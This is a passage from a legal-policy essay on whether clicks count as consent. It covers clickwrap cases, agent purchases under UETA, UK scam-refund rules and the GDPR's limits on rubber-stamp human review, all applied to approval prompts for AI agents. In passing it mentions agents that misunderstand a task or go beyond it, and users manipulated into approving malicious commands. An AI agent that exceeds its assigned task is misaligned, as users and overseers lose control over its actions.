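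In April 2025, the Ninth Circuit decided *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC*. JustAnswer's customers had paid up to $5 to ask an expert a question, then found they had been enrolled in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. Some had seen the words "I agree" beside a box that was already ticked. The court held that a website must explicitly tell people which action will count as agreement. It added that the result might have been different if customers had ticked the box themselves.

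Courts have ruled both ways in 2026. In the Sixth Circuit's *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage, LLC* (2026), Michael Dahdah clicked "Calculate" on a mortgage referral site to see refinancing options and later sued an affiliated lender, alleging that it made at least eight unwanted calls in four days. The court held that the click was an agreement to arbitrate, though it called the adequacy of the notice a close question. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit ruled 2–1 for the customer because a video service had put its notice in small gray type below two large red buttons.

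| Website and year of ruling | Button | Notice | Did the click form a contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | "Register" | "By creating an Uber account, you agree", on a bare screen | Yes |
| Gift-card site, 2022 | "This is correct, Continue!" | "I understand and agree", in tiny gray type | No |
| ClassPass, 2025 | "Continue" | "By signing up you agree" | No |
| JustAnswer, 2025 | "Connect now" | "I agree", with the box already ticked | No |
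| LowerMyBills, 2026 | "Calculate" | "By clicking the button above", with blue links | Yes |
| Zeus, 2026 | Red subscription buttons | "By subscribing", in small gray type | No |

Whether a court treats a click as agreement can depend on which version of a company's screen the user saw. Goldman (2026), in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?*, describes a ruling that another ClassPass customer had agreed to the company's terms, partly because an older version of the screen made clear that she was signing up. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) covers *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, in which the court found that three users of a finance app had not agreed by pressing "Continue" on a 2019 screen. But two of them clicked "I agree" on a 2025 screen after the lawsuit had begun, and the court put their claims on hold for arbitration.

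None of these results depended on whether the customer had read the terms. The Sixth Circuit gives the example of a car buyer who accepts a contract by signing it, even without reading it. Orrick (2026) reports a Pennsylvania-law case in which the court likewise said that an internet user need not read the terms to accept them. Proskauer describes an Indiana case in which the court enforced terms that a cryptocurrency scam victim had accepted on the screen of a Bitcoin machine.

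Judges normally look at a screenshot and imagine what a "reasonably prudent Internet user" would notice, rather than measuring what people do notice. In the Zeus case, two judges thought such a user would miss the link, and the third thought such a user couldn't miss it. Goldman points out in *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation* that neither side had any empirical support. Google's experiments with Chrome warnings show that researchers can collect evidence on how people respond to a screen.

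### What clicking "Allow" could mean

None of these rulings concerns an AI agent's approval prompt, so applying them takes some guesswork. Clicking "Allow" is a clear act, but the user might be accepting a contract, permitting their own agent to act, or giving up a legal claim against the agent's maker.

A user who approves a prompt for `bash scripts/setup.sh` is most naturally understood to be giving the agent permission to run a file. The prompt contains no contract terms to accept. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a click on this sort of button counts as assent to terms only if the screen displays an explicit notice that it does. Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the ruling but disagreed with that rule, would ask what the company could reasonably infer from the click, as the federal appeals court in New York does. Even on that looser standard, the agent's maker could hardly infer that the user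 had agreed to bear any loss the script caused.

A maker that wants users to give up claims needs a different screen. Claude Code's bypass-mode warning, which makes users accept responsibility, is close to a clickwrap agreement. The maker may also rely on terms the user accepted when opening an account. Even then, Proskauer notes, the parties can dispute what the terms cover and whether they are too unfair to enforce.

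A maker could try to add a contract to every prompt through a line such as "By clicking Allow, you accept responsibility for the result". This is plausible, since a court has analyzed a cookie banner as a sign-in wrap, as Goldman describes in *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration*. The extra line might satisfy the rule about explicit notice if it were easy to see. But users would soon stop noticing it, so it would be poor evidence of informed consent.

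The company also has to prove what the user saw. Goldman's *If You Don't Keep Good Records* describes *White v. PayPal*, in which a screenshot of one sign-up page didn't show whether people had to tick the box for the terms, so the company couldn't establish that a user had agreed. Because an agent's prompts differ from one action to the next, a log that recorded "approved" without the text of each prompt would prove very little.

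### When an agent makes a purchase

A purchase also involves a seller, who may know nothing about the user's settings. The main US law here is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person's review, and treats them as tools of the people who use them.

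Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A person can also form a contract with a program by freely doing something that they know, or have reason to know, will complete the deal.

A user who lets an agent shop may have to pay for something they never saw. The seller may not need an approval click, although one would help prove that the user authorized the purchase. If the user reviews and approves the purchase, the agent may not count as an "electronic agent" for that step, but the user would find it harder to deny having agreed.

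Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose someone using a shop's automated checkout types 1,000 instead of 100. They can cancel the order if the checkout gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also notify the seller promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them.

The seller can't remove this right through its contract terms, but it can avoid the rule by showing a confirmation screen with the details of the order. The buyer then has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is usually less generous. The section requires only an opportunity to correct the error, so the screen probably protects the seller even if the buyer dismisses it by reflex. A buyer might argue that the fiftieth identical dialog gave no real opportunity, but the wording offers little support for that argument.

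The text of section 10 covers only errors that a person makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent. If a user asks their own agent for 100 items and it orders 1,000, the agent made the error, and the official comment generally leaves such errors to the law of mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* both apply section 10 to mistakes by the user's own agent, suggesting that users can undo a transaction if the agent gave them no chance to correct an error.

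A user who wrongly approves a purchase has made a human error, but normally while dealing with their own agent rather than the seller's. Section 10 fits much better when the seller supplies the agent, as with a shop's assistant. In that case, a confirmation prompt can remove the user's special right to undo the purchase.

Lawyers are already advising sellers, in Mondaq's *When AI Clicks Pay*, to make sure that a human accepts their terms or that the user has expressly authorized the agent to accept them. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* warns that a company may know its agent acted sensibly and still be unable to prove that the user authorized the specific result. It also discusses Amazon's case against Perplexity, in which Amazon argued that it couldn't distinguish Perplexity's agent from a human user.

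New rules may come first in Europe. Chargeflow (2026) reports that the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, has an article on consumer contracts that AI agents make. The article would require control settings for consumers and disclosure of conflicts of interest, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

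### Laws that require more than assent

Some laws require something closer to informed consent. The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 covers online charges that continue until the customer cancels. The seller must disclose the important terms before taking billing details, obtain the customer's "express informed consent", and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon under this law in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent. In September 2025, a judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon then agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $2.5 billion and give customers a clear button for declining Prime.

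The FTC's case against Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, is closer to the problem of approval prompts. The agency alleged that players could incur a charge by pressing a single button, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, and it didn't accept that press as permission to charge them. In 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds and to stop charging people without their affirmative consent. The FTC brought the case under a general ban on unfair practices, which it can use to challenge one-off charges as well as subscriptions.

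EU data-protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's highest court considered a German lottery site that had already ticked the box accepting tracking cookies. It held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, because the user might not have read the text beside it. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery wasn't consent to the cookies. If an agent's prompt used one "Allow" button both to run a task and to collect unrelated personal data, a click might not count as consent to the data collection for the same reason.

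California's privacy law defines consent similarly. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, and neither does agreement obtained through dark patterns. A design is a dark pattern if it substantially impairs people's ability to choose, and under state regulations the designer's intent isn't decisive. A stream of prompts could arguably impair choice that much even if the maker meant it as protection. But the rule applies to consent about personal data, so it wouldn't by itself invalidate a click that let an agent delete a folder.

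These laws also make it riskier for a seller to rely on an agent's click. A contract may exist under section 14 even if the user reviewed nothing, but a seller that starts a subscription still needs the customer's express informed consent, and a general instruction to "find me a good deal" is weak evidence of that consent.

### Whether unread agreement is a fiction

Many legal scholars think courts are pretending when they find agreement to terms nobody has read. In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) support Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who call most online privacy policies and terms of service "pseudo-contract". On this view, a contract gets its legitimacy from a meeting of minds, which clicking a button above a long unread document can't produce. Kar and Yu want courts to enforce terms only if the company communicated them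 cooperatively enough to create a shared meaning.

Many clickwrap terms would fail that test, and companies would have to present important terms briefly and plainly. Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read even these short versions. They suggest that consumers could use AI agents to refuse objectionable terms automatically, but warn that companies might promote agents that accept too much.

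Boyack (2026), in *Modern Consumer Contracting and Online Terms*, also sees a mismatch between contract theory and how consumers make contracts. Even so, the American Law Institute's 2022 restatement of consumer contract law takes a liberal approach to contract formation.

The main defence of the outward test is practical. A seller can't see what a customer was thinking, and it couldn't rely on any sale if customers could get out of it by saying they hadn't read the terms. The test also protects customers because, as the Sixth Circuit explains, a company can't create a contract by hiding its terms in something that doesn't look like a contract.

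Karl Llewellyn, a leading twentieth-century scholar of commercial law, offered a middle position. He argued that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few terms the parties discussed and gives only "blanket assent" to the rest, which doesn't cover unreasonable terms. This approach would suit AI agents quite well. A user who types "Clean up the PR" and then clicks "Allow" fifty times has specifically agreed to a cleanup, and has at most given blanket assent to reasonable steps towards it, which may not include overwriting the project's shared history.

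Contract law treats conduct as assent when the other side can reasonably infer agreement from it. This outward test seems fairer when a shop relies on it than when the maker of an agent does. The shop sees an order and usually can't know how the buyer came to approve it, while the maker designs the prompts and decides how often they appear. Since most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, a user could argue that the company can't reasonably infer acceptance of the danger from a click. Anthropic could reply that a car buyer who doesn't read the contract has still accepted it, but a car buyer isn't asked to sign fifty times in an afternoon, as an agent's user may be.

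## Refund rules for payments people were tricked into approving

Like the shop, a bank usually can't know why a customer approved a payment. In authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster poses as the police, a seller or the customer's own bank, and tricks the victim into logging in, entering an account number the fraudster supplied and approving the transfer. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Nobody disputes that the victim approved the payment, so the question is how much of the loss they should bear for approving it.

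### When a genuine approval settled the matter

In 2018, a fraudster deceived Fiona Philipp and her husband by claiming to work for a UK financial regulator together with the National Crime Agency. Philipp sent £700,000 from her Barclays account to two accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and attempts to recall the money failed. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023), she argued that the bank should have held back the payments for as long as it had reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

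The court rejected that argument. DLA Piper (2023) reports that a bank has a strict duty to carry out a payment its customer has authorised, whether or not the payment is wise. Travers Smith notes that a bank could promise in its contract to refuse payments it finds suspicious, but the court wouldn't read such a promise into Philipp's contract.

Philipp consented because of a lie, so on most philosophical accounts the consent was defective. But Barclays had no part in the fraudster's lie. Consent can protect an innocent third party that relied on it, even if it doesn't protect the person who obtained it by deceit. The court didn't hold that this was the best way to share such losses. Braithwaite (2026) points out in *Gross Negligence in Bank Payments Law* that the court left refund rules to regulators, who can compromise between policy goals without deriving the result from a legal principle.

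### How the UK scheme shares the loss

UK regulators had already been working on such a compromise. Under a voluntary code, member firms refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, while most firms outside it refunded far less. Refunds have been mandatory since 7 October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) sets out the terms, which cover individuals, very small businesses and charities sending money between UK accounts by Faster Payments or CHAPS, two bank-transfer systems.

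The customer's bank must normally refund the loss within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, but may deduct an excess of up to £100. The firm that held the receiving account then pays half of the refund because it gave the fraudster an account to use. The scheme does not cover ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, payments to the customer's own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, or international payments, so it would not have helped Philipp, whose money went abroad.

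Suppose a customer pays a builder's £12,000 invoice using false bank details emailed by a fraudster. The customer's bank can deduct the £100 excess and refund £11,900, then collect half of that, £5,950, from the fraudster's bank. If it chooses to refund the full £12,000, the fraudster's bank still owes only £5,950. If the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist, the bank can't deduct the excess, so each bank pays £6,000. For a £100,000 invoice, the required refund would be capped at £85,000, leaving the customer at least £15,000 short.

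### Which warnings count

A firm can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Gross negligence is judged against a "consumer standard of caution", under which customers should pay attention to warnings from their bank or the police, report the scam promptly, answer reasonable questions about the claim, and agree to a police report. Failing to do one of these counts as gross negligence only if the firm proves that the failure involved a "significant degree of carelessness". The firm can't use its terms and conditions to demand more caution or to shift the burden of proof.

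Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023), a warning counts only if it is specific to the customer, the scam and the payment, and clearly conveys how likely the firm thinks fraud is. Firms shouldn't refuse a claim because the customer ignored a vague warning, or one that appears with most payments of the same kind.

A customer who goes ahead with a payment after a proper warning isn't automatically grossly negligent. The firm has to consider how certain the warning sounded, how elaborate the scam was, and whether the customer was under the fraudster's influence. It should also ask whether it ought to have stopped the payment itself, because discussing the risk with the customer doesn't transfer all the responsibility for judging it.

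An agent's ordinary approval prompt would fail this test, because it looks much the same whatever the command and usually doesn't say how dangerous the command is. A prompt saying "This script sends your saved passwords to a server we don't recognise, and we think it is malicious" would come much closer to passing.

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, also sets a high bar for gross negligence. Braithwaite reviewed 46 of its decisions on payments, mostly under the older rules for unauthorised payments. The ombudsman ruled on gross negligence in 26 of them and found it in four. It found one customer grossly negligent for continuing to pay into an investment scheme after hearing that it was probably a scam. It cleared another customer of gross negligence who gave their card details and PIN to a caller they believed was from the bank,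 reasoning that many other people would have done the same.

That reasoning would help someone who approved an agent's dangerous command. 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they saw, and conduct can hardly fall far below what we expect of a reasonable person if most people do it. But the ombudsman decides what is fair in each case and sets no binding precedent. Braithwaite also criticises the rules for never properly defining gross negligence.

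### Results so far

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying scams between October 2024 and March 2026. Across the market, firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, but Frontier Economics found that one firm used this exception in over a quarter of cases and others never used it.

The 88% figure leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier's broader measure includes them, so it is lower, but it can be compared with figures from the years before the scheme.

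| Measure | Before the scheme | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all scam losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Losses to international scams, which the scheme excludes | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |

After allowing for seasonal patterns, Frontier estimates that the value of these scams fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. It counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Investment scams often take longer to come to light, so the figures can't yet show whether those fell too.

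The scheme is probably responsible for part of the decline, but it applied to every firm at once, so there is no comparison group. Frontier relies partly on differences between firms. The five that had been receiving the most fraud, relative to their payments, cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five receiving the least cut theirs by 23% at most. This fits the theory that firms act when fraud costs them money. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next. The better evidence is that firms said the refund rule had prompted or sped up their work on fraud.

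Criminals may also have moved to payments the scheme doesn't cover. If we assume the scheme caused the whole rise in international scams, and count the likely fall in scams not yet reported, its yearly result is between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true result is better, because fraud would probably have grown without the scheme.

The core terms look settled for now. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), a consultation planned for December 2026 would cover possible changes, including clearer guidance on the standard of caution. Decisions are due in May 2027.

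### Whether refunds make people careless

The usual objection to refunds is that people take less care with money they expect to get back, which economists call moral hazard. The £100 excess is meant to limit this. The Payment Systems Regulator finds no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. It cites the share of claims refused for carelessness, which is low and has recently been falling.

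That is weak evidence. Firms told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, so refusals could stay low even if customers became more careless. More importantly, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the scheme existed, and the rest can't have become less careful because of it. People could still become less careful as the scheme becomes better known.

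Some customers may also make false claims. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value because the customer took part in the fraud, although a few firms suspect more cases of this than they can prove.

### Narrower rules elsewhere

The EU has chosen a narrower refund right. Under the European Commission's proposal, as Braithwaite describes it, a bank would have to refund the whole loss only if the fraudster pretended to be from the customer's own bank or payment firm. A customer who had been grossly negligent would again have no claim. The Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on the new payment rules in November 2025, but banks don't have to follow them yet because there is a transition period of more than a year after adoption.

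During the negotiations, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) asked lawmakers to consider whether a customer had ignored explicit fraud warnings when judging negligence. This test is reasonable if the warnings are rare and specific. But a firm that can avoid paying refunds by pointing to ignored warnings has a reason to show more of them, and customers will then read each one less carefully.

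In the United States, a federal rule on electronic transfers, Regulation E, gives customers a right to refunds for unauthorized transfers, which are those someone else starts without the customer's authority. A customer who presses "Send" because of a lie has usually authorized the transfer, so this right doesn't cover most push payment fraud. If the fraudster instead tricks the customer into revealing a login code and then sends the money, the transfer is generally unauthorized, and the customer is still protected even if they were careless.

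Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing scams in which victims enter their login details on a fake website and the scammer then takes their money. It does not cover payments that victims approve themselves. The bank bears the loss if it neglected specific duties, such as sending real-time alerts. If the bank met its duties but a telecom company failed to meet its own, the telecom company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

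The person who paid the false builder's invoice would therefore lose at most £100 in the UK, but usually the whole £12,000 under the other three sets of rules.

### Payments that an agent proposes

An AI agent could mistake the same false invoice for a real one and ask its user to approve the transfer. The closest guidance in the UK scheme concerns human helpers. The Payment Systems Regulator says a payment made by an accountant or lawyer can qualify for a refund if the customer personally authorised it. If a customer has given a fraudster control of the account, the fraudster's payments don't qualify, but they may count as unauthorised payments, which have separate refund rules.

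By analogy, a user who approves the £12,000 transfer in a prompt probably has a claim. The user's position is less clear if the agent pays under a standing rule such as "pay invoices under £15,000". The user may not have personally authorised that payment, but the bank could argue that it wasn't unauthorised either, because the user had put the agent in charge. The user might then get no refund under either set of rules. In this case, clicking to approve the payment would protect the user, although companies more often want clicks to protect themselves.

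Purchases by card, such as those OpenAI's dots make, follow different refund rules altogether.

### Deleted files and leaked data

Extending the UK approach to other harmful actions would mean making an agent's maker pay when someone manipulates a user into approving them. The main argument for this is that firms can spot patterns their customers can't. A bank may notice that dozens of people are suddenly paying the same new account, while each victim sees only their own payment. An agent's maker could notice the same malicious package in many users' sessions, if it is allowed to examine them. The experiment by Li, Dai and colleagues showed that users are poor at detecting such attacks alone.

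However, a stolen payment has an exact value, and a refund restores it. The loss from a deleted database depends on whether there was a backup, how long the business was down, and what the data would have earned. A leaked password may cause no loss, or a very large one months later. The maker and the user could still be arguing about the amount long after agreeing on who was responsible. A fixed payment or a low cap would avoid some of these disputes, but would leave the worst losses mostly uncovered.

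The UK scheme also relies on two regulated firms, one at each end of the payment. If an agent sends files to a criminal's server, there may be no firm at the receiving end that can be made to pay half. With an open-source agent such as OpenClaw, there may be no firm at the sending end either. The scheme covers only deception, and many of the losses in earlier sections involved no fraudster, because the agent misunderstood the task or went beyond it.

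A promise of compensation could make people who use agents less careful when they decide whether to keep backups, use a sandbox or turn on bypass mode. It could hardly make them much less careful about individual prompts, since Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands anyway. A refund scheme for agents would work better if its conditions covered those earlier decisions, which people make less often and with more time to think. False claims would also be harder to detect than in banking, because a user could have an agent delete a worthless database and then claim it was valuable.

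The UK's rule on warnings would be much easier to adopt for AI agents than its refunds. If an agent's maker blames the user, a court or regulator could require the maker to prove that its prompt identified the particular danger. They could do this without first deciding what a lost database is worth, as a refund would require.

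## Legal tests for human review that only rubber-stamps

European data-protection law already puts a similar burden on companies that use software to make decisions about people. If a company says an employee checked the decision, it may have to prove that the check was real. Lawmakers were thinking of refused loans and lost jobs, not approval prompts, but judges and regulators have had to work out when someone who confirms a computer's proposal has actually reviewed it.

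### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, and decisions based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

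The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could pay someone to click "Confirm" on every decision and then argue that a human had made it. The EU's data-protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines from 2018. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that human involvement must be meaningful, not just symbolic, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

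A review can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. A clerk whose manager doesn't let them override the score has no authority. A manager who can't interpret the fraud indicators has authority but lacks competence. An expert with two hundred cases to clear in a morning may have both authority and competence, but can't give any case real consideration.

The guidelines aren't binding and don't say how much time or how many reversals would be enough, so courts have had to decide that from the facts.

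### A credit score that settled the matter

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it hadn't made any decision about OQ, because the lender had.

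In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, would owe applicants no explanation, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

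The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had reached the same conclusion. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes the adviser's view that the score largely predetermined the outcome, which made the lender's role purely formal. So a refusal can still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it.

Near-total agreement with a score doesn't prove rubber-stamping, and neither does a 99% approval rate. A lender whose loan officers could really change the result could try to show this from its files, for example with cases where staff looked at an applicant's new salary and lent the money despite the score. The phrase "draws strongly" doesn't make clear how many such cases a lender would need.

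### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked much more closely at the reviewers in April 2023. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious patterns, such as a driver repeatedly canceling rides within a short time. According to Uber, two members of its risk team then made the final decision, following protocols that required them to examine other facts before confirming fraud.

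*Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) reports that a lower court had accepted this in 2021 because two employees had to agree. As described, the procedure comes close to what the guidelines require. The appeal court still ruled against Uber for three of the four drivers, because Uber hadn't shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

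Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). Uber also hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers in Kraków had, according to *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the cases. Uber's messages to the three drivers didn't describe what they had done wrong.

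Uber had held a personal interview with the fourth driver before the deactivation, and its message described the conduct at issue. The court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

Uber lost because it couldn't prove that its reviewers had studied the files behind the software's flags. A record that two people had agreed wasn't enough. The court didn't find that the reviewers had approved the flags without reading them, and they may have studied every file. An interview doesn't prove careful thought either, since an employee can listen and then follow the software anyway, but it gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have. A second employee looking at the same flag may add very little, like the barcode scan in Pablo Garcia's case.

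Two related rulings on the same day concerned requests for information from Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The court treated several of their systems as automated decision-making, including Uber's pricing and Ola's fraud probability scores. It counted the fares as successive decisions that together determined a driver's income, even though a single fare matters little. A company therefore can't always escape Article 22 by dividing an important outcome into small steps.

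The Amsterdam court limited the GDPR's right to an explanation to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Metikoš objects that people also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it. Austria's regulator had ordered one in such a case in 2020. A drawback of the court's reading is that a company that improves its decisions by adding a genuine reviewer may owe the people affected less information about those decisions.

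CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over a different set of deactivations, in which no human took part. The software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

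A fine that large gives other companies a strong reason to add a human reviewer, and some will be tempted to add one who does almost nothing. The Dutch regulator had already addressed this in draft guidance in March 2025. It wanted reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software, and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

A proposal in the Digital Omnibus, the package that would also amend the cookie rules, would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. That part isn't law yet.

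### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 22 becomes relevant once a company has made a decision about someone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how developers build systems that the act classifies as high-risk, including many used for hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, public benefits and policing.

The developer, which the act calls the provider, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system safely. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

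Under Article 26, the organization using the system, called the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the provider must make it possible for a recruiter to see why someone ranked low and to override the ranking. The employer must choose a recruiter who understands the software and is allowed to disagree with it. The provider is mainly responsible if the screen hides the reasons for a ranking, and the employer if the recruiter is overworked.

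None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

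Those standards will matter a lot for automation bias because, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, training and instructions don't reliably prevent it. A provider might try to comply by adding a sentence about over-reliance to the manual, which would probably change very little. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticize the act for focusing on what providers do, when the bias also depends on the setting where people use the system. They propose that the standards draw on current research into how people work with AI.

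The act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate verification matters because a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may simply repeat it.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute the EU guidelines' principle that a token reviewer doesn't count. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

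The UK's current rules also reduce the legal consequences of a token review. The EU prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated unless an exception applies, while the UK now generally allows them, with stricter limits when they involve sensitive data such as health records. UK organizations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

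An employer whose reviewer turns out to be a rubber stamp may thus have made a decision it could lawfully have automated. But if it believed that the review counted as human involvement, it probably never set up the safeguards required for automated decisions, so it would have broken the law anyway.

On 31 March 2026, the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued draft guidance on the new rules for consultation. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*, employers must ensure that a human can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. By this test, rejections are still automated decisions if someone checks them only the week after the emails went out.

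Many employers don't seem to meet the test. The ICO worked with more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). These employers weren't necessarily typical, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

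### Whether official overseers catch mistakes

All these rules assume that a suitable person with enough authority can catch a computer's mistakes. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green challenged that assumption in a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some told officials to use their discretion, and some required meaningful human input. Green concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, a promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency may adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

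A later experiment supports Green. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. Inexperience doesn't easily explain the result, since they worked in the relevant professions, but the candidates they assessed were fictional.

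It is less clear that people defer to machines in particular. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants the same advice and attributed it either to an algorithm or to a human expert. Participants, including a sample of 1,345 civil servants, were no more likely to follow the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm. This isn't very reassuring, because someone who defers equally to every adviser can still be a rubber stamp. But it suggests that training people to distrust computers might miss part of the problem.

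Polish job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The rights group Panoptykon criticized the system, and reports on it mentioned that clerks lacked time and feared repercussions from supervisors. Those are good reasons to suspect rubber-stamping, though the override rate alone can't establish it.

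A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer to a natural test. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and the fault gave some families incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

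The hotline staff were well placed to catch errors. They had heard the caller's account, they could consult other records about the family, and screening reports was their job. I think their case is the best reply to Green, because it shows that oversight can work under conditions an employer can create. But the evidence comes from one agency, and staff caught only some of the errors.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works, and let the public review its case. The AI Act requires providers to make it possible for overseers to override a system, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

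An organization could measure what share of mistakes its overseers catch by slipping known mistakes into the normal flow of cases. It would also need to count the sound decisions they wrongly reverse.

### Decisions about other people and about oneself

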